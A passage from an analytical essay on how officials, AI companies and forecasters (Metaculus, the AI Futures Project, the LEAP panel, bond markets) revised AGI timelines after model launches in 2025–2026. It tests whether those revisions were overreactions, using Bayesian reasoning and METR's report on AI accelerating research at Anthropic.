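By early 2026, the evidence had turned against a plateau, so officials had an opportunity to revise their views. Sacks's public position hardly moved. In November 2025, shortly before Opus 4.5 launched, he blamed hostility to AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could cost America the AI race (Bove, 2026). In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was becoming a panic and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe. In October he disputed Bill Gates's warning that AI could kill a billion people (Terzo, 2026, *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim*).

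These remarks mostly concern danger and regulation. Someone could shorten their AGI timeline by years and still believe that developers should handle safety, so we can't infer from them whether Sacks changed his dates. His claim about competition has also held up reasonably well, since the lead among public models kept passing from one developer to another. His description of models that need constant prompting and checking has held up less well, because agents now complete technical tasks that would take a person many hours.

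Government policy did shift. By May 2026, the administration appeared to have turned around and wanted federal review of models before their release. *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (2026) gives three reasons:

- Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed national security officials, who feared that adversaries could use American AI to attack American targets.
- Other countries were writing their own AI rules.
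- Sacks had lost his post.

On that account, policy changed partly because different people had influence with the president, which is different from one person changing their mind. The circumstances of Sacks's departure are disputed. He said he had used up the 130 days allowed to a special government employee, and Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) reports that he became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers.

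Trump's position is difficult to read as a forecast, because a president can want the government to inspect dangerous models and also want the public to stay calm, whatever he believes about AGI. In September 2026, a few months after the turn towards reviewing models, he phoned in to a technology conference to calm fears about AI. The commentator Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, considered the call staged and thought it had the opposite effect. Fortune reported the same week that Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown.

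### AI companies and safety advocates

R1 also didn't change Amodei's views on chips and dates. In the January op-ed, he and Pottinger expected AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields by 2027. Three weeks later, after R1, Amodei kept much the same date and called export controls "even more existentially important". Anthropic had a commercial interest in controls that hold back Chinese rivals.

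He is clearer than most about what would change his mind. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion, and that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. If China got millions despite good enforcement, he would be wrong. He also acknowledged evidence that complicated his case, praising DeepSeek's engineers and telling ChinaTalk that a new Chinese competitor was a milestone.

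His treatment of contrary results is less convincing. He took the chips DeepSeek reportedly owned as a sign that export controls were working, because without controls it would probably have had a full fleet of better ones. He may be right, but a weak DeepSeek model would have supported the same conclusion more directly, and he named no result at DeepSeek that would have counted against it.

Anthropic was slow to revise its dates too. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September this had not happened across the industry. Yet on 31 August the company's co-founder Jack Clark said things were still pretty well on track for someone to be able to build powerful AI by the end of 2026. The missed forecast depended on how quickly programmers adopt AI as well as on what AI can do, so the miss didn't refute the 2026 date, but it should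 have lowered confidence in that date at least slightly. The company's position on chips stayed the same. In Senate testimony for Anthropic that December, Chhabra (2025) said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead.

Other companies also took the side that suited them. Nvidia, which sells the chips, attacked the diffusion rule before R1, and TechTarget quotes an Nvidia vice president calling it a "sweeping overreach". Mintz reports that American AI companies had joined chipmakers in arguing that export controls stifle innovation, but that some leading AI companies supported tighter controls after R1. This was a real change of public position, but it came just as a strong Chinese competitor gave them a commercial reason for it.

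Safety advocates can be biased too, because a plateau makes their warnings seem less urgent. Mowshowitz's defence of GPT-5 supported what he already believed about AGI. His view of R1 is more reassuring, since he played down a Chinese threat that could have helped him argue for the export controls he favours. He accepted that progress might stall before AGI, but didn't say what launch or trend would persuade him that it had.

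Some advocates treated GPT-5 mainly as a communication problem. They asked how to keep policymakers from overreacting to disappointing launches, and recommended demonstrations that would give officials a gut sense of AI's risks. But a vivid demonstration can cause overreaction as easily as a broken model router can, so anyone who worries about overreaction should worry about it in both directions.

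Greenblatt, who works at an AI safety group, shows that an advocate can pass all four tests. He named his threshold in advance, lengthened his timeline in 2025 even though this made his field's concerns look less pressing, and shortened it again in 2026.

### How policymakers update

Officials can misread a launch even when they have no motive to. The best direct evidence comes from development aid. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, mostly between 2017 and 2019. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies.

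Each participant considered an imaginary aid programme, such as cash payments to families or free school meals, in a place where 90% of children were enrolled in school. They spread probability over a range of possible effects on enrolment. The researchers then showed them two study results, randomly including one that was two percentage points better or worse than the participant's average expectation. Some participants also saw narrow or wide confidence intervals. Everyone then gave a new set of probabilities, which allowed the researchers to calculate how much weight, k, each person had given to the new results:

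new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

The value k measures how far a person moves toward the studies' result. A person with a k of 0 ignores the studies, and a person with a k of 1 adopts their result completely. Good news roughly doubled the odds that k was above one half. In one analysis it raised k by 0.17 on average, but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers kept only values between 0 and 1.

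Participants also paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Someone following Bayes' rule trusts an imprecise result much less than a precise one, but participants treated the two too similarly. This finding is weaker because only one of the three main comparisons was statistically significant.

Vivalt and Coville simulated what both habits would do to a typical participant who read six studies.

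| | Bayes' rule | Typical participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rise in enrolment | 4.1 percentage points | 4.5 percentage points |
| Width of the 95% range | 3.2 percentage points | 2.2 percentage points |

Participants expected effects about 9% too large and had ranges 31% too narrow. The experiment found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers, practitioners and researchers, although it may have been too small to detect a modest one. But policymakers started out expecting larger effects than researchers did, and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

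Aid officials judging school enrolment may behave differently from White House advisers judging AI. The people surveyed were also mostly mid-level staff who had chosen to attend workshops on evidence or stopped at a table near the cafeteria. But if officials judging AI also neglect uncertainty, they will treat GPT-5's time horizon as more precise than it is, even if their briefing includes METR's confidence interval.

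A briefing could add that METR's score rests on only about 80 families of tasks. This may help because participants responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of equivalent confidence intervals. When they had to allocate real money, participants who saw wide intervals were also more cautious, giving 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to further research.

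The tendency to favour good news is harder to apply here, because people disagree about which AI news is good. Sacks described the absence of a take-off as good news, while a company raising money would prefer faster progress. *Belief updating*, an experiment on purely financial decisions, found no such tendency. On climate change, people who strongly believe that humans are causing it have revised their views more after unexpectedly bad news than after unexpectedly good news. People may therefore favour news that fits what they already believe, even when it is unpleasant.

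### Public statements and private beliefs

Readers can learn from the public record when someone took a position, whether they named a threshold and whether they repeated themselves after the evidence changed, but not whether Sacks privately expected AGI in 2028 or 2050. An official who says the same thing after every launch may have a strong and honest prior, be interpreting the evidence to fit their view, or be defending a policy without saying much about their own forecast.

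Private remarks are imperfect evidence of what people believe, too. Kasten's conversations reflect what people in Washington thought better than a press conference does, but he heard from people who chose to ask an AI policy specialist about GPT-5. Someone who asks what would happen after a failure also doesn't necessarily think AGI is unlikely.

Actions can be better evidence when they require giving something up. An agency that closes its AGI preparation programme after a disappointing launch is acting as if AGI is less likely soon, though it may simply need the money. A probability that an official wrote down before the launch, with a date and a definition of AGI, would be far better evidence of whether the launch changed their mind. Trump, Schumer, Sacks and Krishnan gave no such number in their statements on the two launches.

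## Checking a record of updates for overreaction

The politicians who commented on R1 and GPT-5 gave no probabilities to check, but several groups of forecasters published theirs before and after both launches. A series of dated forecasts can show overreaction because someone who moves a forecast too far tends to move it back later.

Forecasters should make any change they expect to make straight away, so their past changes shouldn't predict the next one. An observer can test this by fitting a line to the record:

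next change = a + b × last change

If b is negative, each move tends to undo the previous one, which indicates overreaction. If b is positive, the forecaster keeps moving in the same direction and probably responded too slowly to the evidence.

A forecaster who updates correctly will reverse direction about half the time, so a single reversal is weak evidence of overreaction, with a Bayes factor of at most 2. Even a longer record can be weak evidence. If an overreacting forecaster reverses 70% of the time, seven reversals in ten opportunities favor overreaction by a factor of only 2.3.

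The size and frequency of someone's updates are also informative. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year tournament on geopolitical events. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while weaker ones tended to keep their first judgement or make rare, large changes. Copying this habit won't necessarily make anyone accurate, because those who made small updates did better due to their more accurate initial forecasts. The tournament's questions were also eventually resolved, whereas nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI.

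### Metaculus through 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours compared the Metaculus medians for the start of 2025 and January 2026. Other readings cover some dates between those two and after them. The 26 February reading comes from a copy of the Metaculus page stored by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, and the last comes directly from Metaculus.

| Date of reading | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
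| Early 2025 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 |

The two readings from early 2025 differ by 15 months, more than half of the 28-month delay that 80,000 Hours reported. Longterm Wiki has another copy from early 2026, which has the same number of comments as the February one and shows a median of August 2032. The median can evidently move by many months in a short time, and these readings were taken too far apart to isolate the effect of R1 or GPT-5.

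They do show that the crowd was slow to reverse. In January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the median was still November 2033. By 26 February, three weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models, the median had moved forward by only seven months, to an earlier date. The other 29 months of the reversal came after that. A crowd that overreacts to launches should jump at once and then drift back, but most of this crowd's movement came more than three weeks after those releases.

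An earlier move was much larger. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year before. Forecasters never reversed that move, and every reading in the table is within about two years of October 2031.

Much of the delay in forecasts during 2025 required no bad news. In early 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026, about 21 months away. If they spread that chance evenly, about 11 percentage points of it fell in the nine months to late October 2025. When those months passed without AGI, that probability had to move to later dates. The new median is then the date by which the old forecast gave about a 55% chance of AGI, which is 16 to 21 months after the old median. The median actually moved 38 months later, so the passage of time alone may explain almost half of the delay. The share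 would be smaller if forecasters had expected little chance of AGI in 2025.

A median forecast should therefore drift later in most years in which AGI doesn't arrive, so several shifts later in a row don't prove that forecasters started out too optimistic.

### Turning a median into a probability

The belief-movement budget must be calculated from probabilities rather than median dates, because the same shift in a median can reflect very different changes in belief. The October 2025 forecast put 25 percentage points of probability between October 2028 and its median of June 2033, so it took about one point to move the median two months earlier. It put another 25 points between June 2033 and June 2045, so one point could move the median almost six months later. Squaring the change in years would count the second shift as much larger than the first, even though both reflect about the same change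 in probability.

The table therefore shows the estimated chance of AGI by a fixed date, November 2030, for the three forecasts whose 25%, 50% and 75% dates are all known. Each estimate comes from drawing straight lines between those dates.

| Date of reading | Chance of AGI by November 2030 | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 52% | |
| Late October 2025 | 36% | 0.026 |
| Mid-2026 | 50% | 0.020 |

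The squared changes add up to about 0.045, which is 18% of the initial uncertainty of 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.25. About a quarter of the time to November 2030 had passed, so forecasters had not moved too much overall. About six points of the first drop came from the nine months that had passed without AGI.

The pattern is less reassuring than the total, because the forecast ended up almost where it started and forecasters were no more certain than before. A forecaster who overreacts would produce a record like this, but so would one who updates correctly and happens to get bad news and then good news. The three readings also don't show any swings between them, so the true movement was probably larger.

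### What the AI Futures Project changed, and why

Newspapers exaggerated how far Kokotajlo's forecast had moved, partly because several of them attributed a colleague's forecast to him. When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in December 2025, its website showed results based on the assumptions of his colleague Eli Lifland, who expects AGI later than Kokotajlo does. Readers made the same mistake, including one who commented that a slip from 2027 to 2031 had made them trust the group less. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo told another reader that his own date for an automated coder had moved from 2027 to about 2029. The group later changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first.

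The two men's own medians are for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures come from applying their reported shift of about a year and a half.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
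| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Lifland's forecast moved four years later in 2025, largely because of changes to his methods. In July he cited corrections to the group's earlier forecasting model and "downlift", apparently METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. In November he cited early results from the new model. According to 80,000 Hours, the old model had left out the fact that AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements, and adding this moved the group's dates one to two years later. The group would have needed to correct that mistake whatever OpenAI released in August.

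Kokotajlo had made most of the change to his timeline by August 2025, before the new model existed. He said then that he agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5. In January, the newspapers reported that he had pushed back his forecast as if this were new.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizon doubled every four months, not every 5.5. He also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

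A simple extrapolation shows how much each change matters. The best 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours that April.

| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years, doubling every 5.5 months | 12.0 | 66 months |
| Three working years, doubling every 4 months | 12.0 | 48 months |
| One working year, doubling every 4 months | 10.4 | 42 months |

The faster doubling time shortens the timeline by 18 months and the lower requirement shortens it by about six. Kokotajlo's full model gives earlier dates because it includes AI speeding up its own development, but these proportions are a useful guide. The lower requirement, the only part that depended on his impression of one launch, accounts for roughly a quarter of the change.

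The shorter doubling time came only partly from new evidence. Three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend, but METR's change of tasks in January had also shortened the estimated doubling time. Much of Kokotajlo's revision may therefore have come from remeasuring models that already existed in 2025.

By August 2026, the group had two more ways to forecast an automated coder. In one of them, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled their speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19:

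log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028, very close to his April forecast. The other new method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date. The AI Futures Project found the agreement encouraging, and the overall forecasts moved only slightly earlier. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and Lifland looked at results from a simple version of the speed-up method before choosing his inputs. The group also announced that its future forecasts would assume companies go as fast as technically possible. Some earlier forecasts had allowed for a deliberate slowdown, so this change of definition could explain part of any later move towards earlier dates.

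The group also compared events with its scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. With a dated scenario, forecasters can revise in small steps as results come in, without waiting for a dramatic launch.

The next revision was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A company would choose such an AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. METR's assessment of Anthropic, including its guess that AI caused about 80% of the company's speed-up, prompted the change.

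This record looks more like slow updating than overreaction. Kokotajlo's AGI median changed about nine times from 2018 to April 2026, starting from 2070, and only two changes reversed the direction of the previous one. Lifland's changed eight times, also with two reversals. This is only weak evidence, because Kokotajlo's record would have so few reversals by chance about one time in seven, and a colleague reconstructed some of his earliest medians.

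### Asking the same experts again

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, can follow the same people over time. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040. They used statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

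| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The small average change includes these larger moves in both directions. People who saw much the same nine months of AI news could reasonably weigh it differently, but some of the moves were probably noise.

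The panel's averages didn't swing the way headlines did, although two surveys would miss a swing that happened between them. A panelist who lost confidence in October and regained it by April would seem not to have changed their mind. The question is also about impact by 2040, so a panelist who moved their AGI forecast from 2030 to 2033 had little reason to change their answer.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts suggest that it reacted too little. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's old long-run rate. With METR's newer doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would reach 5.8 hours by then. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

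The experts were even more cautious about eight-hour tasks. Their median date for AI to complete these with 80% success was 2030, but even the seven-month trend would reach that level in about September 2027. They may have expected the trend to slow. Either way, they weren't extrapolating wildly from the latest launch.

### Bond yields around 30 releases

Investors also revise their beliefs about AI, and they trade on them. Share prices such as Nvidia's in January 2025 are hard to interpret, because they depend on one company's profits as well as on the future of AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses US government bonds instead. In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates rise. Rates also rise if people doubt they will live to spend their savings. Either way, a growing belief in transformative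 AI should push bond yields up.

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell around these dates. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and it lasted about six weeks after the release.

To separate good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the Metaculus median for AGI moved earlier or later between 15 trading days before each release and 15 after. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. The researchers then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from each year and corrected for the number of bonds tested. For the good-news releases, the probability of a result this extreme by chance was 0.7% with a window of 15 trading days on each side and 4% with a window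 of 30.

If the bond market overreacted to a launch, yields would fall and then rise again. Andrews and Farboodi found no such rebound within six weeks, but they could have missed a slower one.

The fall is much harder to interpret, because simple theory predicts a rise. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the fall would mean that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. It seems unlikely that three years of AI launches made investors that pessimistic about growth. Another explanation is that AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of the gain in bonds. AI might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default did not move as this would suggest.

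The method for sorting the releases has problems too:

- Any news that moved Metaculus in those weeks counts towards the release, whether or not the new model caused it.
- Six weeks without AGI push the median slightly later on their own, so a launch with no news in it can look like bad news.
- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5, so almost the same window covers both.
- R1 is not among the 30 releases, but Google and OpenAI released models on 30 and 31 January 2025, and the windows around those dates include the panic over R1.

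When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, including R1, the pattern was similar but weaker. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) used a wider set of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed models and rose by about as much around open-weight ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which casts doubt on the division of releases into good and bad news.

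Björkegren was responding to an earlier version of the bond study, from July 2025. It estimated that releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. He called the size of this effect a puzzle. Bond investors may well respond to AI launches, but nobody can calculate whether they responded too much without knowing which belief changed.

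### Did forecasters overreact in 2025?

All the forecasters who gave numbers reversed at least part of their updates. The Metaculus row uses the readings from 80,000 Hours, which give a larger reversal than the April 2030 reading would. The last row is Greenblatt's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the start of 2029.

| | Before | Most pessimistic | Later | Share of the change reversed |
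|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median | July 2031 | November 2033 | November 2030 | About 130% |
| Kokotajlo's AGI median | 2028 | December 2030 | Mid-2029 | About 60% |
| Lifland's AGI median | 2031 | January 2035 | Mid-2033 | About 40% |
| Greenblatt's probability | 25% | 15% | Just under 30% | Almost 150% |

These four tests are not independent, because everyone saw the same evidence and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt discuss their forecasts with one another. One way to tell overreaction from an ordinary change of mind is to check whether anything new prompted the reversal. The forecasters cited new models, new measurements and AI agents that had suddenly become useful. By early February 2026, for example, the programming tool Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release. If the forecasters had simply panicked over GPT-5,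 their dates should have recovered as the disappointment faded, without any new evidence.

But some of this evidence should not have surprised anyone who trusted the existing trend. Extending the four-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of 4 hours 14 minutes for Opus 4.5, which METR measured at 4 hours 49 minutes. On METR's newer tasks, the 131-day doubling time gives about nine hours for Opus 4.6, compared with a measured 12 hours and a very wide interval. A large update in February therefore made sense for people who had expected progress to slow down, while those who had expected the trend to continue needed only a small one.

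Many had expected this because of arguments about computing costs. 80,000 Hours had cited the cost of longer thinking time and an estimate by Ord that reasoning training was perhaps a millionth as efficient as pretraining. In a February addendum, it listed the objections that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year and that Ord's estimate relied on thin data from o1 and o3. Neither objection depended on the new models. People who lengthened their timelines mainly because of the cost arguments probably did give them too much weight.

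The evidence that careful forecasters overreacted is therefore modest. They had real reasons to lengthen their timelines, part of the delay on Metaculus comes from the passage of time, and the most detailed records contain long runs of updates in the same direction. The popular belief that progress had stopped was a clearer overreaction, because GPT-5's own results contradicted it even before the models of 2026 came out.

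80,000 Hours suspected in February that the return to short timelines was also an overreaction. It suggested that AI might have become useful enough to make progress feel faster, even though it was improving at the same pace as before. So far, forecasters have not returned to longer timelines. The medians on Metaculus and at the AI Futures Project moved earlier over the following months, and METR has since found a real speed-up at Anthropic. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be a better test. If 2027 passes without one, despite no deliberate slowdown, and Kokotajlo and Lifland push their dates back again, their records will contain another reversal.

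## When a launch justifies a large change

Most launches should move a forecast by a few percentage points at most. A launch can justify a much larger change when a result falls far outside the forecast range, when measures with different weaknesses agree, when a new method changes the expected rate of progress, or when several surprises point in the same direction.

### Results outside the forecast range

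Wildeford's 90% range for GPT-5's time horizon ran from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. A score of eight hours would have been a good reason to rethink his timeline, if the measurement was sound. But even a forecaster whose 90% ranges are accurate will miss one launch in ten. With eight major launches a year, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so one result slightly outside the range is normal.

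A second measure helps separate a real jump from a faulty score. If 5% of launches beat the range by chance on each of two measures, and the errors are independent, only 0.25% will beat it by chance on both, or about one launch every 50 years. The real rate is higher because most AI measures share weaknesses. For example, METR's time horizon and Epoch's index both rely heavily on programming.

Revenue can also mislead, though for different reasons. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This doesn't confirm that AI is speeding up, because the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share rises even if neither company's growth rate changed. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic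 tenfold. If OpenAI started at $10 billion and grew 3.5-fold every year while Anthropic started at $1 billion and grew tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 4.1-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.4-fold.

### o1 and o3 as a new method

Forecasting from a trend line means assuming that whatever drove past progress will keep working at about the same rate. A new method can undermine that assumption even if the first model to use it scores only a little above the trend. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were a strong example. According to 80,000 Hours, people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would improve models at messier work too, because training them to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well to other tasks. That hope was reasonable enough to justify moving substantial probability to earlier dates, and also widening the range of dates, since nobody knew how much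 progress the method would bring.

Later evidence was mixed. Drawing on Ord's analysis, 80,000 Hours attributed more than two thirds of the gain to longer thinking time. Companies could go from no thinking time to a minute per question, but the world didn't have enough chips for ten or a hundred minutes in ordinary use. If reasoning models had doubled time horizons three times in a year, and two of those doublings came from a one-off increase in thinking time, a forecaster should have expected only one doubling the next year.

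Falling costs weaken this argument. If the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, a hundredfold increase in thinking time becomes affordable in two to three years. Several researchers also argued, in response to 80,000 Hours, that reasoning training raises the limit on what a model can do. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take people more than about ten minutes, however long the models thought, while newer ones can often handle tasks that take people hours. Thinking time and training therefore depend on each other, and the two-thirds figure is weak evidence of how much progress will continue.

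Reasoning training carried over to other work less than hoped. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had lengthened their timeline because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress. The large update in late 2024 was still sensible given the evidence available then. A forecaster who makes such an update should write down what would reverse part of it, such as gains that stay limited to the trained subjects or costs that rise as fast as the scores.

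### How two surprises combine

A forecaster gives a 20% chance that progress has moved to a faster rate. Two models in a row then beat the forecast by one standard deviation, which is exactly what the faster rate predicts. Each result alone has a Bayes factor of e^0.5, or 1.65. The combined factor depends on the correlation between their errors, r:

combined factor = (single factor)^(2 ÷ (1 + r))

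| Evidence | Bayes factor | Chance of the faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| One surprise | 1.65 | 29% |
| Two surprises, independent errors | 2.72 | 40% |
| Two surprises, correlation 0.5 | 1.95 | 33% |
| Two surprises, correlation 0.8 | 1.74 | 30% |

If the errors in two results are perfectly correlated, the second result adds no evidence, because whatever inflated the first score inflated the second equally. Two models' scores on the same test both depend on its choice of tasks and on any mistakes in the times recorded for humans. Models from one company may also share training data that happens to suit the test.

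The correlation between the two surprises can be negative if the forecaster updates the baseline after the first launch. A lucky first score then raises the forecast for the second model, so the second score should fall short. If the second model beats the raised forecast, luck in the first score can't explain the second surprise. If the errors in the two scores are independent and equal in size, the correlation is −0.5 and the combined factor rises to 7.4.

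### Greenblatt and Cotra in early 2026

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beating his expectations "isn't that much of an update by itself", but Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations too. He raised his probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Two independent surprises with a Bayes factor of 1.5 each would be enough to explain that change, and the first alone would have raised his probability only to 21%. If the surprises had a correlation of 0.5, each would need a factor of almost 1.9.

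Besides using scores, Greenblatt set AI to work on two huge programming projects, of a kind that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour, and judged that it completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. The AI could write its own tests and keep improving the program against them, so individual mistakes did little lasting damage. These trials had weaknesses, including their reliance on one person's judgement of the results, but errors in METR's timings couldn't have affected them.

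He also reported evidence against a larger change. On a difficult AI research task, he thought the AI had made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing among them. Although he had doubled his probability of an early date, his median for when an AI company would do better to fire all its human AI researchers than return to 2020-era AI was still early 2031.

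Cotra revised her forecast of the best time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100, seven weeks after publishing it. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to justify this alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day, scored only about six and a half hours. But METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. This count doesn't depend on the fitted curve, although a test with so few unsolved tasks can't distinguish well between strong models.

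Her miss owed more to the growth rate than to the new model. The table extends each model's approximate score to 31 December 2026.

| Starting point | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 5 hours | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 35 hours | 68 hours |

Using the faster rate more than doubles the forecast based on Opus 4.5, and switching to Opus 4.6 adds another 60%. Greenblatt had estimated a doubling time of 135 days the previous August, so much of the case for a higher forecast predated both models. Cotra had raised her January median only slightly above the slow trend, so her large change in March was partly a late response to older evidence.

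Reaching 100 hours by December would take a doubling every 107 days, close to the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues later estimated. But the best public models had reached only 27 hours on harder tasks by November, so nobody can yet tell whether she corrected too far. She changed her automation forecast much less. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. Other forecasters told her that was a bit high, and after Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right again. Completing long programming tasks didn't show that AI had the judgement and creativity that research needs.

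### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The largest revisions of 2026 followed a report rather than a launch. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR staff's work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

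The main public measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave a ratio of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

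In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR was much less sure of its guess that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

How surprising this was depends on what a person had expected. Suppose they expected a speed-up of 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.9 is almost three standard deviations higher, if the 95% interval captures all the error. METR's overall judgement was less precise, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If we treat that as a 90% range, the result is about two standard deviations above 1.2, which is still strong evidence but leaves room for a much smaller acceleration.

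The finding is also closer to what AGI forecasters want to know than a benchmark score is. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She reasoned as follows:

1. Capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
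2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so the work must increase 4- to 9-fold.
3. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the current requirement to perhaps 10-fold.

Anthropic employees had informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold. The match is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them, and each step of the calculation depends on a rough assumption.

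In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon. He updated only moderately towards progress then accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because that depends on whether AI's improvements to itself grow fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns.

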